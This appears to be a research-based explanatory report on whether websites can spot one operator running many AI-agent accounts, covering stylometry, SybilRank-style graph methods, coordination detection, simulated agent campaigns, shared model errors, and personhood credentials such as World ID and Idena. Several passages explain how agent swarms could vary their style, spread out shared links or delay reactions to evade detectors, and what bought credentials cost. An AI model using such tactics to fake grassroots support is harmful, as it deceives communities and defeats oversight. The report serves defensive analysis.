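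They tested one model, which is now old, and they only prompted it. Training a model on a person's writing might produce better imitations. Other results depend on the kind of text. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) reports how often attribution programs ranked the imitated author among their top five guesses. When four models were given five writing samples, this happened for 87% to 93% of news articles but only 26% to 36% of Reddit posts. Little of the news result comes from imitating style, because the models scored 84% to 88% without any samples. On Reddit, the models scored about 19% without samples, so the samples helped, but not enough to make the imitations convincing.

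Milička and colleagues are more positive about models' abilities, and found that some kept very close to the style of the text they were continuing. However, they measured broad qualities, such as how narrative or abstract a text is, which a model can match without reproducing one person's use of semicolons.

A campaigner's copies only need to write texts that seem to come from different people, not to imitate anyone in particular. The campaigner succeeds when a verification program compares two of the accounts and returns "different authors". The failure to imitate specific people is therefore much less reassuring for the town than it is in a murder investigation.

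Writing style could still help if GPT-4o leaves the same excess variety in every imitation, because its versions of two different people may then resemble each other. Zeng and Nini compared imitations with their targets rather than with each other, so their results don't settle this. Such a trace would be enough to raise suspicion on a site that bans AI text, but on a site that allows AI assistants, it would also appear in the comments of honest residents who use them.

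### When strangers write alike

People who use the same assistant lose some of what makes their writing distinct. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked 81 people to write personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies. They wrote some texts alone, and for others they edited a draft by OpenAI's o4-mini until it sounded like them. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, but by LUAR's measure, an edited text was still more like other people's edited texts than like the same person's unaided writing. The participants mostly didn't notice this, and felt the edited texts represented their style as well as the ones they had written alone.

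A verification program could therefore wrongly attribute a resident's unaided and edited comments to different people, and her edited comment and a stranger's to the same person.

Earlier experiments support this. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a computing conference, cites work by Padmakumar and He in which people who used an AI model wrote essays that were less diverse as a group. It also cites Doshi and Hauser, who found that ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another.

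Agents' writing is likely to converge further when no human edits it. *Artificial Hivemind* collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. The average similarity of a model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a self-help page, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

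Answers that express different ideas can also score above 0.8 for similarity, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that all answers to the same request, taken together, did so two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. It is unknown how similar people's answers would be. Schaeffer's team tried to collect some from paid online workers but left them out because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

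How much of a text an assistant writes also affects how recognizable its style is. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared texts written by eight models with human texts that AI had only edited. Only the fully generated texts had a consistent signature, mainly in the variety and unpredictability of their words. The edited texts were hard to tell from human writing. Residents who let an agent write their whole comment are therefore more likely to look like copies than those who ask it to tidy their own.

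A site can allow for all this by setting its threshold with texts from unrelated people who used the same assistant. Suppose 1% of pairs of texts by strangers writing unaided are similar enough to match, but 20% are when the strangers use the same assistant. Even if every pair of the campaigner's copies matched, a match would raise the odds of a shared operator only fivefold, while a site that relied on unaided writing would estimate a hundredfold increase. If the campaigner varied the copies' voices until only 20% of their pairs matched, a match would be no evidence of a shared operator.

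## Can coordination expose a group whose members each look ordinary?

A site can sometimes expose a group of ordinary-looking accounts by comparing who their friends are, or what they share and when. Both comparisons have uncovered many fake accounts, though mostly before language models could run such accounts. The comparisons work less well against fake accounts that befriend real users and vary what they post, as AI agents can.

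### Tracing trust through friendships

In 2011 Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain, had 14 employees checking accounts that users had reported. Only about 5% of those accounts were fake. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, built a program called SybilRank to give the employees a better list. It works in four steps:

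1. Divide a fixed amount of "trust" equally among some accounts that staff have checked and know to be real.
2. In each round, have every account pass all its trust to its friends in equal shares.
3. Stop early. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of accounts, so a network of millions needs a few dozen at most.
4. Divide each account's trust by its number of friends, and rank the accounts by the result. The likeliest fakes are at the bottom.

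An account's trust is proportional to the chance that a short random walk ends there. The walk starts at a known real account and repeatedly moves to a randomly chosen friend. It can reach the fakes only through a friendship between a fake and a real person, which researchers call an attack edge. If there are few attack edges, most short walks end before crossing one.

Cao and colleagues give an example with five real accounts and four fakes, where a single attack edge joins the two groups. Two of the real accounts start with 324 units of trust each. After four rounds, the real accounts have between 30 and 48 units per friend, and the fakes have between 5 and 18. If the program ran indefinitely, every account would have 27 units per friend, so the ranking would be useless.

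They also proved a limit on how many fakes can outrank real accounts. If an attacker makes *g* friendships with randomly chosen real people in a network of *n* accounts, and the real accounts are well connected to one another, that number grows at most in proportion to *g* × log *n*. Creating more fakes, or more friendships among them, doesn't raise the limit.

Tuenti staff checked random samples from the bottom of the ranking of 11 million accounts. Nearly all of the lowest 50,000 were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Higher up, the share dropped abruptly to about 50% and then to 10%, because fakes with many real friends ranked well. Tuenti kept its estimate of the total number of fakes confidential, so outsiders can't work out what share of them the ranking found.

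SybilRank also doesn't show who runs an account. The 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts formed many separate clusters, presumably because they belonged to unrelated attackers. A site could treat each cluster as possibly run by one operator, but Cao and colleagues didn't test whether that would be accurate.

#### Fakes with real friends

*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) found a very different pattern among more than 660,000 fake accounts banned by Renren, then China's largest social network. Over 70% had no friendship with any other fake. The largest connected group contained 63,541 fakes, with 134,941 friendships among themselves and 9.8 million with real people, or 73 times as many. A method that looks for groups with few outside friendships relative to internal ones would not find this group.

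The sample may exaggerate how rarely fake accounts befriend one another. One of the detectors that caught these accounts looked for rapid friend requests, so it would have missed fakes that befriended only one another. Tuenti was also unusual in admitting people only by invitation, so a new fake always had a link to whoever invited it. But the fakes on Renren had made millions of real friends.

Real people accepted only 26% of the fake accounts' friend requests, compared with 79% of those from normal users. Yang and colleagues could therefore catch the fakes individually, by flagging accounts that sent more than 20 requests in an hour, had fewer than half accepted, and had friends who mostly didn't know one another. In a test on 1,000 fakes and 1,000 normal users, this rule caught 98.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the normal users.

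*Íntegro* (Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues, 2015) assumes that fakes will befriend some real users. It estimates how likely each real user is to accept a fake's request, using details such as gender, number of friends and time since the last update. It then gives the friendships of likely victims less weight, so that less trust passes through them. This prediction is harder to manipulate than one based on the fakes' behavior, because an attacker doesn't control the victims' accounts.

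In a February 2014 test at Tuenti, 95% of the 20,000 accounts that Íntegro ranked lowest were fake, compared with 43% of the 20,000 that SybilRank ranked lowest. SybilRank had done far better there in 2011, but the two tests aren't strictly comparable because the later one covered only active users. Some of the fakes that SybilRank missed had more than 300 friends, while the average user had 254.

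#### What agents change

These networks had no language-model agents. A fake on Renren relied largely on an attractive photo, whereas an agent can join a cycling club's group, chat for a month and then send a few friend requests to people who know one another. Such an agent would probably pass all three parts of Renren's rule.

The proof behind SybilRank would offer little protection either. It allows for some number of misplaced fakes per attack edge (a friendship between a fake and a real account), so once each of an operator's 300 copies has one real friend, it no longer guarantees that any of them will rank low. Boshmaf and colleagues cited a price of $26 or less for 1,000 real friends, so 20 friends for each of 300 copies would have cost at most $156.

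Íntegro should hold up better, but it was trained to recognise people who accept requests from strangers. If agents win over more cautious people, it will underestimate the number of victims. In simulations, Íntegro did about as well as the older SybilRank when its predictions were random guesses, so poor predictions would remove its advantage without making it much worse than SybilRank.

Many sites can't use either method. The town's street poll has no friendships to follow, and newcomers to a social network have too few. Tuenti left out everyone who had joined in the previous 30 days because they would have looked like fakes, so it would have left out an operator's new copies too.

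### Comparing what accounts share

In a longer version of the Renren study, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2014) found that fake accounts that weren't friends with one another still acted together. Similarity methods look for such coordination in what accounts post, such as links, hashtags and reposts.

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) describes the usual approach. The analyst makes a table with a row for each account and a column for each item, such as a post, and gives rare items more weight because sharing a popular one is weak evidence of similarity. The analyst then calculates how similar each pair of rows is and links only the most similar pairs of accounts. The linked accounts form a coordination network.

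Suppose 100 accounts discuss the street closure on a local forum, and three of them, A, B and C, each share two links:

| Link | Accounts that shared it | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| council notice | 80 | 0.81 | yes | no | yes |
| newspaper article | 50 | 1.10 | no | yes | yes |
| obscure traffic blog | 2 | 3.93 | yes | yes | no |

A link's weight is ln(1 + *N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that shared the link. Each account is represented by a list of weights, with zero for each link it didn't share. The cosine similarity of two lists is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For A and B, the similarity is 3.93² / (4.01 × 4.08), or 0.94.

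A and C score 0.12, and B and C score 0.22. Every pair shares exactly one link, so without the weights all three pairs would score 0.5.

#### How much similarity is too much?

The 2020 paper compared accounts by the posts they had retweeted and kept the most similar 0.5% of pairs. Because that cutoff is a fixed percentage, it keeps some pairs even when nobody is coordinating. For example, 1,000 accounts whose retweets all overlap a little form 499,500 pairs, and the cutoff would keep about 2,500 of them.

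In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) instead ask how similar two accounts would be by chance. Their program randomly reassigns items to accounts 100,000 times, roughly preserving how active each account is and how popular each item is. The pair's p-value is the share of runs in which the random similarity is at least as high as the real one. A small p-value means chance is a poor explanation for the similarity.

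The correction makes a large difference because very active accounts overlap by chance. In data from a Cuban campaign, the typical chance similarity of two equally active accounts rose from about 0.2 when each had used ten hashtags to over 0.9 when each had used 500. Two pairs in that data had a similarity of about 0.74, so a fixed threshold would have treated them alike. However, the p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair and above 0.9 for the more active pair.

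Silva and colleagues tested several methods of combining the evidence, using nine campaigns that a platform had attributed to state actors. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random campaign account as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, where guessing gives 0.5. The best method averaged about 0.75. It separated the two groups almost perfectly for a Venezuelan campaign but scored 0.34 for an Iranian one, where the ordinary accounts looked more coordinated than the campaign's.

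These scores cover only about half of the roughly 9,800 campaign accounts, because the method requires at least ten posts per account and ignores items that fewer than ten accounts used. In the street poll, each account answers only once, so there would be nothing to compare.

#### Campaigns and like-minded people

A coordination network shows which accounts are similar, but not why. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) combined five kinds of similarity, including shared images and vocabulary, and found 11 large groups. These groups contained 542 accounts, or 1.1% of the 49,333 that had any similarity to another account. The study describes them as possible campaigns or factions, and a faction may consist of people who simply read the same sources.

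*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes coordinated behaviour, meaning exceptional similarity, from inauthentic behaviour, which involves deception. Viral trends and hashtags can make strangers act alike. The paper labels accounts in its 2019 British election data only as coordinated, because the data do not show whether the accounts were authentic.

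The random comparison used by Silva and colleagues accounts for how active people are but not for what they care about. Two keen cyclists will share more cycling articles than expected by chance, and the program will count that as evidence of coordination.

### What simulated campaigns show

Researchers rarely know for certain which accounts on a real platform share an operator, but in a simulation they do, because they create all the accounts. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) put 50 agents on a simulated version of X. Ten were assigned to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 had personalities based on real Twitter users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. All 50 ran on the same model, Llama 3.3 70B.

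The campaign agents worked under three conditions. In the first, they knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew which accounts were their allies. In the third, they also reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed tactics, which another agent combined into a joint plan. Each condition ran three times, for 50 rounds.

| Measure | Goal only | Allies known | Joint planning | Other 40 agents |
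|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible links within the campaign that agents used | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | not given |
| Share of the campaign's reposts that went to allies' posts | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 | not given |
| Similarity of reposts | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Similarity of original posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |

Measured by how much they interacted, the agents were almost as coordinated when they knew their allies as when they planned together. Some explained that they were reposting a message because teammates had already supported it. But knowing their allies increased coordination in what they reposted by less than half as much as joint planning did. Still, an operator evidently doesn't need to send constant orders, so a site that looks for a central source of commands may find none.

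The column for agents that knew only the goal is more relevant to detection. These agents didn't know who their allies were, but their reposts were already far more alike than those of the other agents, with a similarity of 0.28 against 0.11. All the agents used the same model, so the difference must come from what the researchers told them.

But the comparison was easy because the other 40 agents had varied personalities and disagreed about the candidate, while the ten shared a task and a hashtag. A fairer test would compare the ten with ten independent supporters of the same candidate. Orlando and colleagues had 20 sympathetic agents but didn't report their similarity separately. They also didn't run a detector, and the campaign agents' task was to be visible, not to hide.

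The simulation's small scale also matters, because ten agents have only 90 possible one-way links among them and can easily use most of those over 50 rounds. A campaign of 1,000 accounts on a real platform would have 999,000 possible links and might use only a tiny fraction. A simulation can show that certain instructions produce a pattern, but not how common that pattern is among real people, which a site would need to know before acting on it.

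Larger simulations have the same limitation. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates influence campaigns with up to 100,000 agents. It records every step from private instructions to public posts and compares each campaign with a matching run that has no campaign agents. Because these records show exactly which accounts took orders from whom, researchers could use them to test detectors. But Olejnik and colleagues say their measurements of influence apply inside the simulator and are not estimates of real persuasion.

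### Can a swarm hide its common purpose?

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue that AI swarms can escape tests of this kind. Detectors look for accounts too similar to be independent, but the agents in a swarm can pursue one goal while varying their tone, content and timing and responding to what happens around them. Operators could also train them to imitate the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements.

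The article doesn't test its argument with an experiment, but nothing it describes requires a new invention. Older campaigns were repetitive because people had to write the material and schedule the posts, work that agents can now do.

Coordination may expose a swarm because its copies can't vary everything. To be useful, they must act in ways that favour the operator's goal, and that shared goal must leave some joint trace. Schroeder and colleagues partly accept this argument. They recommend that platforms constantly monitor for improbable coordination, which they call an "imperfect fingerprint", mainly to make swarms more expensive to run.

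Coordination does leave a trace, but it may be too faint for a site to use. Suppose a campaigner runs 300 copies of an agent and has a list of 100 articles in favour of car-free streets. Each copy shares five of these articles, chosen at random, among 95 unrelated links of its own. About 77% of pairs of copies will then have no campaign article in common, and most of the rest will have just one, so a method that compares accounts in pairs will find little sign of coordination.

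Coordination still leaves a trace in the group's combined activity. Together the copies share campaign articles 1,500 times, or about 15 times per article. A site could notice this surge, but it would then have to decide which accounts were responsible. Residents who really want the street closed will be sharing the same articles, and a local campaign group may have sent all its members the same list. Support for the closure is the only trait the copies can't avoid having in common, and honest supporters have it too.

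Coordinated behavior helps expose a group only if the members' shared opinion doesn't explain it. Olejnik and colleagues suggest looking at how accounts divide up roles and how they adapt after feedback. For example, 40 accounts with no visible connection might all drop an argument within an hour after it fails in a thread that most of them never visited. Honest supporters would have little reason to do that. Nobody has yet measured how often this happens by chance, and an operator could make the pattern harder to detect by delaying each copy's reaction by a random few days.

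### Shared mistakes

Shared errors look like a promising way to detect copies of one agent. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two accounts that make the same mistake seem more likely to have a common source than two that are both right. Teachers use the same reasoning to catch pupils who copy. Copies of one agent will often make the same mistakes, as Bara found when a model kept misreading the same memo in the same way.

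Unfortunately, different models also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten choices per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

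When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer slightly more often if they came from the same company. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer matched on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. These models are now old, and if the trend with accuracy has continued, current ones will be harder to tell apart by their mistakes.

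Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, also found that errors were only modestly more correlated between related models than between unrelated ones. They had 15 models judge whether claims were true, and read the judgements from the models' internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. A website sees only an agent's answers, so it couldn't repeat this measurement, but it has no reason to expect a larger difference.

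Suppose that when two agents both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer 95% of the time if they are copies and 60% of the time if they use different models. One shared mistake then multiplies the odds that two accounts use the same model by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. Ten shared mistakes would multiply the odds by about 100 if the mistakes were independent, which they probably aren't. Even if the site identified a shared model, the accounts could still have different operators.

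People share mistakes as well. If the council's leaflet gives the wrong date for the closure, hundreds of residents will repeat it. A shared mistake helps expose a group only if honest participants had no common source for it.

The campaigner's own instructions could cause such mistakes. If the campaigner writes in the prompt that the street has 14 shops when it has 11, many of the copies may mention 14 shops, even if their style and arguments vary. Other people's agents would not have that prompt, so they would be unlikely to make the same mistake even if they ran on the same model. Neither study of errors tested this, because the researchers asked every model the same standard questions and gave none of them an operator's instructions. The site would also have to check for an innocent source, such as an old newspaper article. Once one comment mentions 14 shops, residents who read it may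 also repeat the number innocently.

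## Can proof of personhood limit one operator to one voice?

Proof of personhood gives each human at most one credential in a system, ideally without revealing who they are. If the town accepted one poll answer per credential, the campaigner would have to find 300 people willing to hand over their credentials to get 300 votes, rather than just start 300 agents. That is harder, but operators have gathered credentials on a larger scale. On Idena, a blockchain network that tested its members every few weeks to check that each was a separate human, 23 operators came to control about 40% of the accounts.

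### Four ways to enrol each person once

Whoever issues the credentials has to notice when someone who already has one comes back for another.

One way is to enrol everyone at the same moment, since nobody can be in two places at once. The town could hold several gatherings at noon on the same day and give an anonymous token to each person present. Computer scientists call these events pseudonym parties. They need no documents, and they meet Douceur's condition that all tests happen at the same time. But anyone working at noon gets no token, and the organisers of each gathering have to trust the other organisers not to invent attendees.

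Acquaintances can also vouch for one another. In Proof of Humanity, a blockchain project, an applicant submits a video and a deposit, and at least one member vouches for them. Other members then have several days to challenge the application in an online court. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev et al., 2020) calls such approaches subjective, in contrast to identity systems that rely on statements signed by an outside authority. The weakness of vouching is that someone with two circles of friends who don't know each other may be able to enrol once in each.

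Biometric systems compare a newcomer's body with those of everyone already enrolled. World ID, the best-known example, uses the iris.

Finally, an issuer can rely on government documents, since states already tell their citizens apart. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-of-Identity* (Cerezo Sánchez, 2019) proposed letting people prove anonymously that they hold a national identity card or electronic passport, to limit how many computers one person could run in a blockchain network. But a person with two nationalities may have two passports, and a dishonest state could issue documents to people who don't exist.

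### How a credential can be both unique and private

If the issuer gave every resident a numbered card and every website recorded the number, the websites could combine their records and follow each resident around the internet. A privacy-preserving credential avoids this in four steps:

1. **Enrolment.** The resident's phone picks a secret number, calculates a second number from it and sends only the second to the issuer.
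2. **Check for duplicates.** The issuer compares the resident's iris or document with its records. If the resident is new, the issuer adds the second number to a public list.
3. **Zero-knowledge proof.** When the resident opens the poll, the phone proves that it knows the secret behind one of the numbers on the list, without revealing which one.
4. **Per-site code.** The phone combines the secret with the site's name to produce a code, and proves that it used the same secret. The site stores the code and refuses a second answer that comes with it.

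A small example shows how this can work. Suppose the resident's secret is 6, and each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The entry on the public list is 2⁶ = 64, which leaves 18. The poll uses 3 in place of 2, and 3⁶ leaves 16. A local forum uses 13, and 13⁶ leaves 6. The resident's code is always 16 at the poll and always 6 at the forum, and the two sites can't match the codes without the secret. With numbers this small, the sites could find the secret by trial and error, so real systems use enormous ones.

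To prove that it has the secret behind entry 18, the phone picks a random number, say 25, and sends the remainder of 2²⁵, which is 8. The site sends back a random challenge, say 2, and the phone answers with 25 + 2 × 6 = 37. The site then checks that 2³⁷ and 8 × 18² leave the same remainder. The remainders match, at 16, because 2³⁷ equals 2²⁵ × (2⁶)². The answer doesn't reveal the secret, because the site never receives the 25. A phone without the secret would have to guess the challenge in advance. A real credential needs a more elaborate proof, since it also has to hide which entry belongs to the resident.

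### The personhood credentials proposal

The most prominent case for such a system is *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), a paper by 32 authors from organisations including OpenAI, Microsoft and the University of Oxford. It sets two requirements: an issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential, and nobody can trace a holder's activity across sites, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records. Credentials should also expire, or holders should periodically prove themselves again, so that stolen and transferred credentials stop working.

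Adler and colleagues don't favour any particular issuer. For instance, a state could give a credential to everyone with a tax number, without using biometrics. They also list four areas of risk: unequal access, threats to free expression, the power of issuers and websites, and attacks or errors.

Adler and colleagues argue that AI can't forge personhood credentials because it can't pass as a person in the physical world or break advanced cryptography. Both premises describe AI as it was in 2024, and the system would need replacing if either failed. Even if both hold, they don't stop an operator from paying real people to enrol. Adler and colleagues also write that malicious actors would find it difficult to obtain many credentials, but that depends on how willing people are to enrol for money.

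They prefer several competing issuers, which gives people a choice and keeps any single issuer from becoming too powerful. But each person is limited only to one credential per issuer. If the town accepted five issuers, each resident could hold five credentials, and the campaigner would need 60 helpers instead of 300.

The town also has to keep out people who live elsewhere. A credential that shows only that its holder is human would open the poll to everyone the issuer has enrolled. Adler and colleagues suggest combining it with statements about other facts, such as where the holder lives. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) begins to work out the cryptography for credentials that can also carry facts such as age or affiliation.

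#### A version for European wallets

Adler and colleagues did not settle who should issue credentials. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes building on the digital identity wallets that European Union states must offer residents by December 2026. Once per period, an issuer checks that a wallet holds a valid state identity and signs a fixed number of tokens, *k*, without seeing them. A site accepts each token once. The issuer can't recognise a token it has signed, so it doesn't learn which sites the wallet's holder visits.

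This design doesn't yet limit anyone to *k* visits. The issuer counts tokens by a pseudonym that the wallet generates, and current wallets let people delete a pseudonym and get a new one, which comes with another *k* tokens. A site also can't tell whether two tokens came from the same person, so it can't ban someone for the rest of the period. Porcelli accepts that comments and votes need per-site codes instead, and that no wallet yet limits each person to one code per site.

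#### The objection that people have ties

*Personhood credentials* treats the problem mainly as telling people from machines. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *Compressed to 0*, object to that approach in general, though they were writing about blockchain systems. They argue that a label of "verified" or "not verified" ignores who pays, informs or controls the people behind the accounts. They would rather describe identity through many overlapping groups and give more weight to proposals that unite people who usually disagree.

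Discounting agreement among people who are connected would make it harder for one operator's recruits to win by numbers alone. But 300 neighbours who all want a quieter street may also know one another, and the rule would discount their agreement too. The rule also requires information about people's connections, which personhood credentials would hide.

### World ID and the arithmetic of irises

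World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, enrols people with the Orb, a sphere that photographs the face and irises. World says it has verified about 18 million people, a figure Porcelli cites. Anyone in more than 150 countries can download the app, but they must still visit an Orb to prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

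The system turns each iris into a code and compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled. Two photographs of the same eye rarely give identical codes, so the system has to accept near matches. It may therefore wrongly match a newcomer to somebody already enrolled and turn them away, or fail to match a returning person and give them a second credential. Stricter matching reduces the first error but increases the second.

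Mistaken refusals become more likely as the system grows, because each newcomer faces one comparison for every person already enrolled. If a single comparison gives a false match with probability *f* and there are *N* people enrolled, the newcomer's risk is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

or roughly *f* × *N* when that is small. The rates below are assumptions to show the effect, not measurements of World's system.

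| Assumed false matches | Risk for a newcomer with 18 million enrolled | Risk with 8 billion enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per million comparisons | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 per billion | 1.8% | nearly 100% |
| 1 per trillion | 0.0018% | 0.8% |

A false match rate of one per million comparisons would be excellent for unlocking a phone, which compares its owner with one stored record. It would halt enrolment here, because each new person is compared with every stored record. At one per billion, a system growing to 18 million people would wrongly turn away about 0.9% of them, or some 160,000 people. At one per trillion, a system for the whole world would still wrongly turn away about 32 million.

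Requiring both eyes to match greatly reduces false matches. If each eye gives a false match once per million comparisons and the errors are independent, both do so only once per trillion. But a returning person escapes notice if either eye fails to match. If each eye fails 1% of the time, about 2% of repeat visits would produce a second credential. The campaigner would need about 15,000 repeat visits to get 300 extra credentials this way, so relying on ordinary errors is a poor method of attack. Deliberate fraud is more worrying. World itself expects that "determined actors" may fool or compromise an Orb, according to its white paper, as quoted by Ohlhaver and colleagues.

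#### Regulators and sold accounts

World has given people its cryptocurrency for enrolling, and regulators have objected both to the payments and to the scans. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call*, lists several orders:

- In May 2024 Hong Kong's privacy commissioner told World to stop scanning, calling its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive."
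- In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there, because it had obtained consent by offering tokens.
- In October 2025 the Philippines' privacy commission told it to cease and desist, finding that the tokens amounted to "undue influence."

Authorities in Spain, Portugal and Indonesia have intervened too. Some of these orders make it harder to enforce the limit of one credential per person, because an issuer that deletes every record of someone's iris cannot recognise them if they return to enrol again.

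People have reportedly sold World accounts as well. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite press reports from 2023 that sellers on Chinese social media and shopping sites offered verified accounts from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. One report put the price at $30 at one point. These second-hand reports describe advertisements and don't establish how many accounts were sold. At $30 each, 300 accounts would cost the campaigner $9,000.

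### Idena's puppeteers

Idena launched in August 2019 to give every member an equal vote and an equal income in its own currency. Every one to three weeks, all members had to solve six picture puzzles within the same two minutes. A puzzle showed a set of photographs in two orders, only one of which told a story. Ohlhaver and colleagues think a quick person could maintain two accounts, or very rarely three, but their evidence is only anecdotal.

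Reportedly, no bots got through between launch and May 2022. That is weak evidence about how today's models would do. Porcelli cites a program that is more accurate than humans on most visual-reasoning tests.

Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked up a fifth of each account's earnings, and anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw that money by closing the account. Buyers had little reason to trust sellers, because a seller who had handed over the key and been paid could still use it to withdraw the locked money first.

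So operators hired people instead. In December 2020 a Russian operator told Idena's team about finding more than 500 people to take the tests for pay, and an Indonesian operator later had over 1,400 paid accounts. Some operators supplied modified software that hid the secret key from the person solving the puzzles. Idena put a warning for these people on the puzzle page, but few left their operators.

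The business could be very profitable. An account's median reward was $14 per round. The researchers used national income figures to estimate median pay in Indonesia at $0.72 an hour, so 15 minutes of work would have cost an operator about 18 cents. What operators actually paid is unknown.

#### How the researchers found them

In March 2021 Idena began to let accounts join declared pools, whose members could share one computer instead of each running their own. This saved operators money and let everyone see which accounts belonged to which pool.

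Ohlhaver and colleagues combined the blockchain's public transaction record with chat messages, including operators' private messages to Idena's team. They examined by hand all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts, looking for signs that someone other than the members held the keys. In many cases, accounts joined or left a pool at the same moment or one right after another. Members also sent the operator money they had earned before joining, when the operator had not yet done anything for them. All 31 pools showed signs of shared keys, though the evidence was mixed for two.

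The researchers then treated pools that sent each other money as one entity, which reduced the 31 pools to 23 entities. These made up less than 0.6% of the separate parties on the network. The shares are for May 2022:

| Who controlled the accounts | Share of accounts | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The 23 entities | at least 40% | 48% |
| The three largest of these | 19% | 24% |
| Members outside any pool | 27% | 18% |

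The evidence is strong that operators held the keys, but less certain that the members were "puppets" who didn't understand what they had given up. Some may have knowingly paid an operator to handle everything. The researchers argue that such a service would have advertised and drawn complaints. They knew of no such ads or complaints, but they didn't search the chat channels systematically. Their best evidence is that two operators with about 14% of all accounts said they paid people to take the tests.

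The town wouldn't need to settle whether the helpers understood the arrangement, because one operator controls the accounts either way. The true concentration may also have been higher, because the researchers didn't check another 84 pools for shared keys. Those pools had between 15 and 100 members each and contained 21.5% of accounts. Two of the three researchers hold Idena's currency and one founded the network, though the result is unfavorable to it.

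Idena was small, with 15,778 accounts at its peak, and it paid people to take part. A poll without rewards would attract fewer professional operators, but a campaigner could pay them.

#### Why the operators lost the vote

Idena gave each pool one vote, however many accounts the pool had. Pools with more than 15 accounts held 61% of all accounts but only about 2.4% of the votes. Members outside pools held 89% of the votes, so they could change the rules.

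Operators accepted this because they cared more about money than votes, and pooling cut their costs while rewards still went to each account. An operator who cared more about votes, like the campaigner, would have kept the accounts separate. Accounts could also leave a pool and regain their votes after three rounds.

The researchers also had a public ledger to study. But with the unlinkable credentials that Adler and colleagues propose, a site would receive 300 valid codes with nothing to connect them. The privacy that protects honest residents would also hide a group of rented credentials.

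### Who is using the credential now?

A credential shows that a human once enrolled, but not that this human is acting now, has made an independent choice, or has kept the credential from an agent. Each of these three conditions needs a different check, and only the first has a fairly good one.

World's new product for the video service Zoom shows how an issuer can check who is present. It compares the face image from the Orb with a new selfie and with frames from the call. If all three match, a badge appears beside the person's name. The badge lasts 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend that to 30 days, so for most of that time it shows only that the right person was there earlier.

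Frequent checks prevent someone from selling a credential once and never returning, but an operator can still pay the holder to come back for each check, as Idena's members did. Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that stopping sales leads operators to hire people. They have only one case, but the order of events in it fits their argument.

A face check can't tell whether the holder later lets an agent write the comment or cast the vote. Porcelli's design deliberately allows this, and in it a program that spends a person's tokens looks exactly like the person and can do no more than the person could. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World, too, now offers tools for verifying AI agents. Lending a credential to an agent doesn't harm the poll if the agent serves its owner.

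The harm comes when the holders all serve one campaigner, and a better credential can't reveal that. Several cryptographic methods try to make such deals less attractive:

- A voting system can prevent voters from proving how they voted, so that a buyer can't check what they paid for. This fails if the buyer holds the key and casts the vote.
- A holder can prove that they have unrestricted use of their key, which rules out some automated ways of selling control over it. The proof doesn't establish that the right person has the key.
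- A token can be built so that anyone who uses it can steal the seller's secret. This may deter people from selling to strangers, but less so if they have no idea what the secret is worth.

#### What a credential does to the price

Even so, a credential makes each extra voice more expensive. Porcelli cites Mehta's study of a marketplace where AI agents hire people. In that study, jobs that included credential fraud and bypassing login checks paid a median of $25. At that price, 300 credentials would cost $7,500.

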